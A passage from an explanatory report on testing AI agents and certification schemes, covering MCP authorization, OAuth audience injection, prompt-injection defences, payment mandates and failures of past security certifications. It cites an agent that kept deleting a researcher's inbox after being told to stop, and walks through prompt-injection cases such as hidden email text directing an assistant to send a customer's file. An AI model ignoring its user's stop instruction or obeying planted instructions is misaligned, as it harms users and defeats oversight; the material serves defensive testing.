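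The event covers client ID metadata documents, ordinary access with OAuth tokens, and an MCP extension called *enterprise-managed authorization*, which *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (Raj, 2026) dates to 18 June. With the extension, the loan officer no longer approves each tool. Calder's staff login system gives the assistant a signed statement about her, and the assistant exchanges it at Tessel's authorization server for an access token. This lets Calder decide centrally which tools its agents may use. Tests have to concentrate on the signed statement, because no person sees the request. Participants check its issuer, audience, type, signature and client ID. A natural negative test is to give Tessel's authorization server a statement addressed to the travel company's server. The extension is optional, so a contract that requires only "MCP authorization" does not require it.

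The event is easy to pass. A participant needs only one tick in its results table, and a tick requires success with only one partner. In the rules' example, a fictional login server fails one kind of login with a partner but still receives the tick because that login worked with other partners. The published steps include refusing a request that has no token, but no step requires a tester to send a token meant for another service.

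These rules suit an event meant to find out what works and encourage companies to take part. When the results appear, a buyer should check the individual boxes for the exact pair of products it intends to use, because being a "successful participant" could mean as little as one feature that worked once.

### When the specification is wrong

A product can fully meet a flawed specification and still be open to attack, as the Pixel 10 Pro was. Researchers look for such flaws by *formal analysis*, using models like those Golaszewski and colleagues built of C2PA. They try to prove, for example, that no attacker in the model can obtain someone else's token. When the proof fails, the point of failure often reveals an attack.

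*A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0* (2016) found four attacks on the OAuth authorization protocol. The responsible working groups confirmed them, and the paper proved a corrected version secure. Banks use a stricter profile of OAuth called the Financial-grade API (FAPI). *An Extensive Formal Security Analysis of the OpenID Financial-grade API* (2019) found attacks on FAPI and on some of the protections it borrowed, including PKCE. These attacks worked even when all traffic was encrypted and the attacker controlled only some of the parties. The paper also proved a repaired version secure.

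In 2024, researchers at the University of Stuttgart found another flaw, this time in OpenID Connect, FAPI 2.0 and several related standards. It concerns the way a client proves its identity to an authorization server. The client signs a short statement whose audience field names the server it is meant for. Many standards allowed the client to fill in the server's *token endpoint*, the address where it exchanges codes for tokens. Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues (2026), in *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice*, explain the attack, which they call *audience injection*:

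1. A malicious authorization server publishes its own issuer identifier but gives an honest server's token endpoint as its own.
2. The client wants to identify itself to the malicious server, so it signs a statement addressed to that token endpoint, which belongs to the honest server.
3. The client sends the statement to another of the malicious server's addresses, such as the one for cancelling tokens.
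4. The attacker presents the statement to the honest server and poses as the client.

The client and the honest server have both followed the standard, and every signature is genuine. The attack works only if the client uses the same ID and key at both servers.

MCP makes those conditions easier to meet. A client ID metadata document gives an assistant the same ID at every authorization server, and an assistant that proves its identity by signing statements can list its public keys in the same file. MCP makes signing optional, so many assistants will not be exposed. The check on issuer identifiers doesn't protect the exposed ones, because the malicious server gives its own identifier correctly.

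To fix this, the client puts only the authorization server's issuer identifier in the audience field. But some authorization servers accept only their token endpoint there, so a repaired client can't log in to them normally and needs a workaround, such as a separate key for each server.

The tests had to change along with the standards. According to *OSW 2026 Progress Report on Handling an Actionable Security Vulnerability* (2026), one of the experts involved pointed out on 9 October 2024 that OpenID's certification tests allowed several audiences in one statement and needed an update. The editors changed FAPI 2.0 on 2 December 2024 without giving the reason, to avoid alerting attackers. The university's press release dates the discovery to the summer of 2025, which can't be right because this change came earlier. In March 2025, a vulnerability database assigned the flaw a number and listed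 the OpenID Connect specification itself as the faulty item (GCVE, *FKIE_CVE-2025-27370*, 2025).

A security proof covers only the protocol and the attacker described in its model, so the University of Stuttgart's *Audience Injection* (2026) overstates the case when it describes a successful proof as ruling out every conceivable attack. The 2016 proof, for instance, assumed that developers followed OAuth's security recommendations, and Zhou and colleagues found that many do not. Formal analysis and conformance tests are therefore useful for finding different faults, and a drafter should prefer a specification that has been formally analyzed before paying for conformance tests.

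Calder can test whether an assistant has the repair. The tester sets up an authorization server whose metadata lists a second server's address as its token endpoint. The tester then lets the assistant identify itself at another address and reads the audience field of the statement the assistant sends. That field should contain only the first server's issuer identifier.

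## Checking that an authorized action is one the user meant

Suppose Calder's loan officer also lets her assistant open loan files and read and send her email. An applicant sends her a message with a sentence under his signature, in white letters on a white background, that tells any AI reading it to send another customer's file to an outside address. When she asks the assistant to summarize the morning's messages, it reads the hidden sentence, treats it as an instruction and sends the file.

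Every authorization test still passes because the token is genuine and unexpired, the mail server is its audience, and its scope covers sending mail. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the six authorization changes in MCP's July revision, and none of them deals with what the user asked for.

The scope "may send email" covers any message to anyone for as long as the token lasts. The officer meant something much narrower that morning, and the token has no field for recording that. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for.

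### The confused deputy

The problem is older than AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the compiler's directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records with debugging output.

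The compiler had some authority from its user and some of its own, and couldn't specify which applied to a particular file. Hardy points out that its code was correct when the programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when someone gave the compiler the extra permission. His remedy is a *capability*, a single object that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would have had to supply a capability for the billing file, and he didn't have one.

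That works for a compiler because its code keeps the user's file separate from its own. A language model, however, receives the officer's request and the applicant's email as one run of tokens. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". He doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection completely, and recommends ordinary code that limits what the system can do. He also relays a simple rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the material it is reading. Under that rule, the assistant would lose access to the loan files as soon as it opened the applicant's email, so it couldn't look up the applicant's own file to answer him.

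An agent can exceed its user's wishes without any attacker. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, cites the case of a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. It had access to delete mail, and her instruction was only text for the model to follow.

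### Narrower scopes

The simplest remedy is to give the agent narrower permissions. Calder could replace "may send email" with "may save drafts" or "may reply to people already in the conversation", either of which would have kept the loan file inside the bank. A tester can check either restriction by presenting the narrower token and trying to send an email to someone outside the conversation.

The mail service must first offer such a scope, and common scopes are much broader. In Yan's study, three people labelled 120 MCP tools by what each tool can do, such as spend, send or delete. Broad "read", "write" and "admin" scopes reproduced the full set of labels for only 16.7% of the tools. Someone who approves "write" may not know whether that lets the agent edit a note or pay a bill.

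Narrow permissions also mean more interruptions. If a permission covered only "send this reply to this person", somebody would have to approve every message separately. People respond to the interruptions by widening the permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had used a mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

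### Asking the user before the agent acts

A drafter can write that approval into a clause:

*Clause H. Before the agent sends a message outside the bank, the application MUST show a person the exact recipient, text and attachments. It MUST NOT send the message without that person's approval, or if any of the three has changed since the approval.*

The tester approves a message, swaps the attachment before the message is sent, and checks that nothing arrives. The application has to enforce this requirement, because whether a model asks for approval is a behavioural property. In *DelegationBench* (2026), models acted without asking in only 2 of 600 cases where the policy required approval, but ordinary code can block an unapproved action every time.

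Clause H can't ensure that the person will notice a wrong request, and sometimes the prompt doesn't contain enough information to show that the request is wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice lines into a report, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so the user would have to know how the agent made the file to see the problem.

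Three experiments from 2026 measured how often people approve requests they should refuse:

| Experiment | What people did | Wrong requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers did coding work, with one dangerous command swapped into each session | 86.4% |
| Yan | 34 people approved or denied each of 18 everyday actions, 7 of which went beyond the task | 40.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 people per design made 12 decisions each, half of them on harmful requests | 55.0% with an ordinary prompt, 24.2% with the best design |

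Anthropic's testers did worst. They also saw the fewest wrong requests, which is probably closer to real use. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention *approval fatigue*. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing the prompts with its own software. But even if real developers caught three times as many, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

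In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone proves little. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may pay more attention to a plan than to a single command, though a plan also contains more to disagree with.

In Yan's experiment, people's judgement depended on the action. Of the 34 who decided on every action, 30 approved an unrequested call to the airport, but only 12 let the agent read private messages. Another group could set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions referred to them. Yan assigned some late recruits directly to this group, so assignment was not fully random. Still, the comparison between groups gives no reason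 to expect that setting rules in advance would solve the problem.

More informative approval prompts reduce harmful approvals but slow decisions. Hossain and colleagues found that harmful approvals fell from 55.0% to 43.3% when the prompt showed exactly what the agent would do, and to 32.5% when it added the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. A statement of the combined effect, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", lowered the rate to 24.2%, but this last drop could be due to chance. The median decision took 33 seconds with that design, compared with 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt. At that speed, 100 approvals would take the officer 55 minutes, so Calder should reserve them for actions that are hard to undo.

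### Buying running shoes with a signed mandate

An approval is more useful if other companies can check it. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to make this possible. Its *mandates* are signed statements of what a user has authorized an agent to buy. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has a checkout mandate, which the shop checks, and a payment mandate for the companies that handle the money. The launch version instead had intent, cart and payment mandates, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The details may change again. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body for login standards, announced in April that it would develop specifications for agent payments from AP2 and a Mastercard design.

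Suppose the loan officer tells a shopping agent to buy "running shoes, at most 120 euros" and goes to bed. The purchase could go like this:

1. The agent turns her request into two *open* mandates, which set limits for a purchase it has yet to find. The payment mandate gives a maximum of 12,000 cents and a list of allowed shops. The checkout mandate lists the item numbers that the agent may choose from.
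2. A *trusted surface*, a screen that ordinary code controls, shows her the limits. She approves them with her fingerprint, and the surface signs the mandates. They include the agent's public key, so no other program can use them.
3. Overnight, the agent finds a listed pair for 109 euros. The shop signs the basket, and the agent signs two *closed* mandates for exactly that basket.
4. The company that holds her card details checks the payment mandates before it releases a payment token. The shop checks the checkout mandates before it completes the sale.

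| Question | How a checker answers it |
|---|---|
| Is the amount within the limit? | 10,900 cents is below 12,000, and the currency matches |
| Is the payee allowed? | The shop is on the signed list |
| Is the item allowed? | Its number is on the signed list |
| Is the mandate still valid? | Its expiry time has not passed |
| Did the right parties sign? | A trusted key signed the limits, and the agent's key signed this basket |
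| Are these the shoes she wanted? | No check is possible |

The first five answers each have an obvious negative test, such as a basket that costs 120.01 euros. That test is worth running because AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines the limit in whole cents but gives an example with a maximum of 100.50. A programmer who followed the example might write a checker that treats a limit of 12,000 cents as 12,000 euros and accepts prices up to a hundred times too high.

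A tester should also try to buy two pairs with one mandate. AP2 forbids the agent to do this, but it makes refusing the second purchase optional for the payment companies ("MAY"). An agent under an attacker's influence could ignore the rule, so a buyer's contract should require the payment companies to refuse.

The checker compares item numbers that the agent chose, and never receives the words "running shoes". If a web page with injected instructions led the agent to list hiking boots, and the officer didn't notice them on the screen, the boots would pass. AP2 explicitly leaves out how the agent works out what the user wants. Even correctly listed shoes might be the wrong width for her. The limits AP2 defines also don't include a delivery address, so the right shoes could go to a stranger unless the shop checks the address another way.

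AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can prevent prompt injection, and it requires implementers to treat every AI agent as a potential attacker. A mandate limits the damage. If the payment companies refuse second purchases, the officer can lose at most 120 euros, paid to a shop on her list. This protection requires the shop, the payment companies and the agent's maker to support the protocol.

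She could also stay awake and approve the final basket herself. AP2 allows this, and a shop can require it when the limits leave something unclear. She would see the actual shoes, but she would have to be available and attentive.

### Letting ordinary code decide where data may go

Another design keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains that CaMeL combines two models with different privileges and a system for labeling data.

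Suppose the officer asks her assistant to find the date an applicant proposes and send him a confirmation. The first model receives only her request and writes a short program that fetches his latest email, extracts a date and sends a reply. A second model reads the email, but it has no tools and can only return a value. Ordinary code runs the program and labels each value with its source. Before sending anything, the code checks the labels against a policy, for example one requiring a recipient's address to come from the officer's contacts, not from the text of an email.

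The hidden sentence about the loan file reaches only the second model, which cannot open or send files. At worst, that model returns a false date. But the assistant can't carry out a request such as "do whatever this email asks", because the model that plans the work never receives the email.

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents ordinary tasks and plants attacks in the material they read. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares three of them:

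| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, of 629 | Tasks completed without an attack, of 97 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 | 29 (30%) |
| SecureClaw | 4 | 59 (61%) |
| Progent | 24 | 59 (61%) |

SecureClaw's developers ran CaMeL's released code through an adapter to compare it with their own system, so the 30% figure may understate what CaMeL can do. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, gives one reason why results depend on the set-up. The first model must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs an exact description of the output format, which AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions lack. The missing descriptions can be added once for each set of tools.

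*CapLite* (2026) tested defences with small language models, and CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks. CapLite, the paper's own design, let none through and completed as many tasks as CaMeL at less than a fifth of the cost. Three other defences completed 6 to 12 percentage points more tasks under attack than CapLite, but each let through between 214 and 676 attacks.

False data is harder to stop than false instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), only CaMeL's strict mode blocked every attack that used false data, and complete policies are difficult to write. *The LLMbda Calculus* adds that systems like CaMeL often relax their guarantees to stay usable. A reviewer should therefore start by checking the policy's exceptions.

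The policy check is ordinary code, so a laboratory can test it without a language model. The tester replaces the second model with a script that always returns the attacker's address, and confirms that the system sends no message. The result should be the same on every run, and it doesn't depend on how easily an injection can manipulate the real model. A similar script can replace the shopping agent and submit a basket totaling 120.01 euros.

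### What remains behavioural

An agent can stay within the limits and still do something the user didn't mean. It might reply to the right applicant with the wrong interest rate, or buy a poor pair of shoes from an approved shop. Checking for this means comparing the action with what the user meant, which usually takes a person or another model.

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans start in "auto mode", in which a classifier model reviews each action and blocks those that look risky or don't fit the request. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the action, which a check of the user's account permissions would presumably have allowed.

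The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, compared with the 13.6% that people caught. In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts (ten runs of each of 72 scenarios) succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. By the rule of three, 720 independent trials would put an upper bound of about 0.4% on the success rate, but if the ten runs of a scenario tend to turn out alike, the bound for new scenarios is closer to 4%. Attacks that Apollo Research designed to find the classifier's weaknesses still got past it 7% of the time after Anthropic strengthened it.

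These results are good, but they are estimates from samples, as in the test of Clause B. Calder can produce its own estimates by staging requests and writing down the intended recipient, text and attachment beforehand, so the tester can compare them with what the agent chose.

The estimate is more useful when combined with a tested limit. If sampling suggests that the shopping agent buys the wrong thing at most once in 50 purchases, and a mandate caps each purchase at 120 euros, the average loss is at most 2.40 euros per purchase. Without the cap, the error rate alone would not limit the loss.

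## Running a certification scheme: certified products that were insecure

Calder can test its own chatbots and agents, but its customers have to trust the results it reports. A *certification scheme* is the organisation, rules and lists through which somebody declares that products meet the requirements and can later withdraw that status. Whoever sets one up has to decide who does the testing and who pays for it, what a certificate covers, how long it lasts, what happens when the product changes, and who can withdraw it.

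Computer security has had large schemes of this kind since about 2000. They have certified chips, online shops and certificate authorities that turned out to be insecure, and the cases show what can go wrong with each of these choices.

### Self-declaration or outside testing

Self-declaration is cheap and quick, which is presumably why C2PA's programme began with self-reported evidence. Outside testing costs more and is worth the money only if the testers find faults.

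Visa, Mastercard and other card companies require every business that handles card data to meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Each quarter, an online shop fills in a questionnaire about its own security and has an approved company scan its website remotely. A business may also need an on-site audit, but only if it handles more than about a million card transactions a year.

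In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) tested the scanning companies. They built an imitation shop with 35 security flaws that they could switch on and off, 29 of which were the scanners' responsibility, and bought scans from six companies for $250 to $2,995 a year. All six certified the shop while it still had major flaws, such as sending sensitive data unencrypted. Some scanners detected a database that anyone on the internet could reach, an automatic failure under the industry's guidelines, and certified the shop anyway. None of the approved companies found the planted SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker run database commands by typing them into a web form.

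Rahaman and colleagues also scanned 1,203 real online shops and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have made them fail certification. The researchers had to limit their scans to avoid disrupting the shops, so they may have missed other violations.

On-site audits can miss faults too. In 2013, the US retailer Target was officially compliant when it lost the details of 40 million payment cards through insecure practices inside its network. A remote scan could not have checked that network, but Target was presumably large enough to need an on-site audit as well.

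### Who pays the tester

In most schemes, the company that wants the certificate pays for the assessment. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined two privacy seals funded this way. Websites paid up to $7,999 a year to display a seal from TRUSTe, and up to $7,000 for one from BBBOnLine. Edelman compared the lists of certified sites with data from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised. SiteAdvisor's software registered at websites with disposable email addresses and installed their downloads on test computers, to detect which sites sent junk mail or spyware.

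| Popular websites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites are. TRUSTe had certified 1.7 of every 1,000 trustworthy sites and 3.8 of every 1,000 untrustworthy ones. Edelman attributes this to *adverse selection*, in which the companies with the most to hide have the most reason to buy a certificate that is easy to get. By SiteAdvisor's later measurements, the untrustworthy share of TRUSTe's members grew from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006.

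TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Neither fact shows that the rejected applicants were the dishonest ones. By Edelman's account, TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years and had required no changes in response to 3,416 complaints.

TRUSTe may still have applied its own rules correctly. Edelman gave an email address to one certified site, Maxmoolah, and the address then received 485 emails a week as a result. TRUSTe's rules required a way to unsubscribe but did not limit the amount of email. Visitors, however, probably took the seal to mean that the site was safe.

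BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, but it had issued only 631 privacy seals when Edelman wrote, and it later closed the programme to new applicants. Three of 287 sites with its seal were bad, which is too few to establish that the seal was better than none. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's table shows BBBOnLine members doing slightly worse than other sites, but the difference was not statistically significant.

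In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman points out that certifiers earn a fee for each certificate they issue and nothing for rejecting an applicant. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) see the same conflict of interest in the laboratories that vendors pay to evaluate their security products.

A more recent accusation concerns Delve, a start-up that automates the paperwork for security certification. In March 2026, an anonymous whistleblower accused the company of faking compliance for hundreds of customers (deepdelver, *Delve*, 2026). According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the whistleblower claims that Delve fabricated evidence for two widely used security standards, SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and sent customers to audit firms that approved the evidence without real checks. These claims come from one anonymous source,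 so they shouldn't count as an established failure. But a scheme can rule out the alleged arrangement by forbidding the company that prepares the evidence to choose the auditor. IANS also warns that customers may be liable if they relied on a worthless certificate.

### What the certificate covers

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) explains that the vendor writes a document called a *Security Target*, which sets out the scope of the evaluation and the product's security requirements. A private laboratory then checks the product against this document. The vendor usually starts from a published template for that type of product, but has some freedom to leave out awkward parts.

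Janovsky and colleagues describe a certified network camera whose evaluation report included the assumption that attackers had "no chance to connect any malicious devices into the local network", so the laboratory probably never tested the camera's network interface. They also mention a version of Windows that was certified on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile. Either certificate could be accurate and still be of little use to a buyer whose network has an intruder on it.

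A certificate can also cover a component that the product doesn't use. ScreenOS, the operating system of Juniper's NetScreen firewalls, got the random numbers for its encryption keys from Dual EC, a generator that NIST had standardised and many cryptographers distrusted. Anyone who chose one of Dual EC's constants in a particular way could predict its output and read the encrypted traffic. Tom's Hardware's *Juniper Backdoor Only Possible Because Of NSA's Own 'Dual EC' Backdoor* quotes Juniper's assurance that this did not matter, because ScreenOS used its own constants and passed the output through a second generator. The second generator was approved under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, but ScreenOS didn't actually use it.

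In December 2015, Juniper announced it had found unauthorized code in ScreenOS. Researchers worked out that somebody had replaced the constants in the random number generator Dual EC, which allowed the attacker to decrypt customers' traffic. A second generator should have prevented this, but Wong explains that ScreenOS never called it. The routine that restarted the generators always set a shared variable to 32, and at that value the program skipped the second generator.

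A laboratory can test a random number generator by giving it fixed inputs and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. ScreenOS's second generator could have passed this test because it worked correctly, but ScreenOS never ran it. Similarly, an image generator could contain a certified signing library but not call it when someone exports a video. To catch this kind of failure, the tester has to examine the finished product's output.

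### How long a certificate lasts, and what an update does to it

A Common Criteria certificate applies to one fixed configuration of a product. An evaluation takes months or years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a vendor that finds a flaw must either ship a fix that moves customers off the certified version or leave them running a certified version with a known flaw.

The standard allows a vendor to make minor changes through a *maintenance update*, without a full re-evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues read the documents for 25 updates to products in which a flaw was found after certification. One update, three years after certification, fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was certified. Another left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual so that users would keep it switched off. According to the documents for several updates, the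 flaw was outside the scope of the certificate, but the reasons are in a report that the public can't read.

Renewing certificates doesn't guarantee that anyone will find an old flaw. The German company Infineon makes security chips for passports, computers and login devices such as the YubiKey 5. In September 2024, researchers disclosed EUCLEAK, a flaw in the chips' cryptographic library. The duration of one step in producing a signature depended on secret values. An attacker who held the device could measure the chip's electromagnetic signals during that step, work out the private key and clone the device. Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, credits the discovery to Thomas Roche and others at the security firm NinjaLab.

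The flaw was there for 14 years, from 2010 to 2024, while the chips and library went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations, at the two highest grades for resistance to attack, and almost 30 maintenance updates. There were probably far fewer than 80 independent attempts to find the flaw, because an evaluation of a smartcard can rely on the certificate of the chip inside it, and the same laboratory usually carries out a product's later re-evaluations. The laboratories keep their methods and results confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether they never measured that step or measured it and missed the signal. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, some products with certificates from Germany's cybersecurity agency had to be certified again with updated software.

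AI products change much faster than smartcards, so a certificate that took a year to obtain might describe a version that nobody uses any more. An automated interface test suits this problem because the maker can rerun it on every release.

### Who finds out about a flaw, and who can withdraw a certificate

In 2017, seven years before EUCLEAK, researchers disclosed ROCA, a worse flaw in another part of Infineon's software. It affected how Infineon's chips created keys for RSA, a common signature method. The keys worked normally but had a mathematical pattern that let an attacker calculate the private key from the public one, without touching the card. The chips would have passed every time in a test that only made a key, signed a message and verified the signature. Again, nobody outside the laboratories knows exactly what the evaluators did.

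Estonia's national identity cards contained one of the affected chips and had a certificate from 2013. Janovsky and colleagues report that Austria sent an incident memo to all EU members on 20 June 2017. It named two vulnerable card products and the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. Estonia's cards used a different chip with the same library, so the memo did not alert the government. The government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before local elections in which people could use the cards to vote online.

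Janovsky and colleagues wrote software that reads certification documents and maps which certificates refer to each other. It linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found 119 more that referred to those. But an automatic search starting from the memo did not find the Estonian card. An expert first had to notice that the products named in the memo shared a library. A public list of each product's components would have made that step unnecessary.

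A scheme also needs someone with the power to act. DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that browsers trusted to vouch for websites. An audit certificate dated 1 November 2010 confirmed that it met two European standards for such companies. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, reconstruct what happened the following summer:

| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | An intruder gets into DigiNotar's outer network |
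| 1 July | The intruder reaches the part that holds the certificate servers |
| 10 July | The intruder issues the first false certificate |
| 19 July | DigiNotar detects the break-in and begins revoking the false certificates it knows about |
| 28 August | Someone publishes a false certificate for google.com, which DigiNotar has not revoked |

By then, attackers had used the Google certificate for weeks to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran. The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others, because DigiNotar kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had altered the logs.

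OPTA, the Dutch telecoms regulator, found that a single username and weak password gave access to all of DigiNotar's certificate servers. DigiNotar's bankruptcy trustee argued that auditors had never objected to this set-up. OPTA replied in *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar* (2012) that an auditor's silence about a security measure does not show that the measure meets the standard. It also found that DigiNotar had broken the standard's rules on access rights and separation of roles.

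Tweede Kamer's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2012), a letter from the interior minister to the Dutch parliament, helps explain why the auditors missed such a basic fault. They had concentrated on management systems and had not looked closely enough at the computers. They reported only departures from the standard, so a reader couldn't tell which requirements they had checked. The government had relied heavily on their reports. The minister promised that auditors would state what they had tested and with what result, that deadlines for repairs would be shorter, and that the regulator would make visits. She decided not to have the government take over all the audits, because that would threaten the small pool of private experts.

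Withdrawal was complicated too. OPTA supervised only the certificates that DigiNotar issued for legally binding signatures. It ended DigiNotar's registration for those on 14 September 2011, so DigiNotar had to revoke them. Dutch notaries and bailiffs went to court to keep theirs until they had replacements, but lost. OPTA had no power over the website certificates that the attackers had abused, so browser makers had to remove DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities. The industry later developed public logs that anyone can search for false certificates.

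*DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability* (Schultze, 2011) began a discussion on Mozilla's security mailing list, in which participants asked whether Mozilla should keep accepting reports from DigiNotar's auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers. One suggested suspending an auditor for six months if a company it had passed was later compromised, for a year the second time and for life the third. That could punish a careful auditor for bad luck. Schultze's idea of requiring fuller audit documents instead of a one-page statement is easier to defend, and practice has moved in that direction. For example, PKIoverheid (2025), the Dutch government's certificate system, published an incident report about something as minor as a missing internal audit at a subcontractor.

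### Whether higher levels go with fewer flaws

Individual disasters can't show how certified products do in general. Janovsky and colleagues collected the records of 5,356 Common Criteria certificates, 1,631 of them active, and used software to match the products with the US National Vulnerability Database. When they checked a sample by hand, 89% of the matches were correct. (They also collect FIPS 140 records, but their statistics cover only Common Criteria.)

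The study found at least one recorded flaw for 362 certificates, or 6.8%. The true share must be higher, because the software could match only 684 certificates to any product in the database, and not every flaw gets an entry. Smartcard makers rarely use the database, so the rest of the analysis leaves smartcards out. About 59% of the recorded flaws became public after certification. The rest were already public, though some vendors may have fixed them before the evaluation.

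Common Criteria grades products by *evaluation assurance level* (EAL), which combines separate requirements for testing, documentation and other work. Janovsky and colleagues calculated how products' grades correlated with the number of flaws found while their certificates were valid, and with the average severity of those flaws. A correlation of −1 would mean that a higher grade always went with fewer or milder flaws, and 0 would mean no such relationship.

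| Grade | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall level (EAL) | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.33 |
| Configuration management | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Procedures for fixing flaws | +0.06 | +0.14 |

Products certified at higher levels had about as many known flaws as others, but the flaws tended to be less severe. Janovsky and colleagues call the link with severity strong, but a correlation of −0.28 means that the level accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the severity rankings. The correlation also doesn't prove that stricter evaluation made the flaws less severe, since vendors may seek high levels for products that are simpler or built by better engineers.

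The paper reports finding no positive correlations, but it tested only for negative ones. The +0.06 in the last row would have passed the same test run in the opposite direction. One possible reason for this positive correlation is that vendors with good procedures for fixing flaws also publish more of them, in which case a count of known flaws partly measures vendors' honesty.

Certification is hard to judge by its famous failures, because an uncertified product with the same flaw might never attract anyone's attention. Researchers study certified chips intensively because the chips protect passports, payments and logins, and the certification documents help them. The team that broke Google's Titan security key in 2021 used public certification reports to find other cards built on similar chips.

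Defenders of certification can add that nobody observes how the same product would have turned out without it. If a laboratory makes a vendor fix ten flaws before launch and misses an eleventh, the public hears only about the eleventh. This is a good reply to the claim that EUCLEAK proves evaluations useless, but it doesn't show that evaluations are worth their cost, because a certifier who wants to claim a benefit lacks the same comparison.

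Rahaman and colleagues planted the flaws in their test shop, so they could measure what the six scanners missed without comparing the shop to an otherwise identical uncertified one. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against those scanners than breaches of certified shops would be.

### Sorting the failures by question

| Question | Certified products that failed it |
|---|---|
| Does the product meet the specification? | Infineon's chips did not protect their keys, online shops broke the card industry's rules, and DigiNotar broke the rules on access. ScreenOS skipped its approved generator |
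| Is the specification sound? | NIST's standard included Dual EC. TRUSTe's rules did not limit junk mail |
| Do people use the product as the specification assumes? | The camera and Windows certificates assumed surroundings without attackers |
| Does that use reduce harm? | TRUSTe's seal may have drawn visitors to riskier sites, but Edelman did not measure the harm |

Most of the worst cases are in the first row, although certification is meant to answer that row's question. An AI scheme has an advantage if its clauses are interface requirements, because a buyer can repeat the tests and catch a careless laboratory. But it has the older schemes' weaknesses. A content credential, for example, depends on a certificate authority, as DigiNotar's customers did, and often on a secure chip.

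### A checklist for an AI scheme

These rules are for a scheme that certifies image generators against the clause on signed manifests, but most would also suit logs or access tokens.

1. Allow self-declaration only where a false claim would do little damage, and show on the public list which products a laboratory has tested.
2. Have the scheme collect the fees and assign the laboratory. Charge the same for a fail as for a pass.
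3. Regularly send each laboratory a product with planted faults, such as a generator that signs JPEGs but not PNGs, without revealing that it is a trap. Suspend laboratories that pass it.
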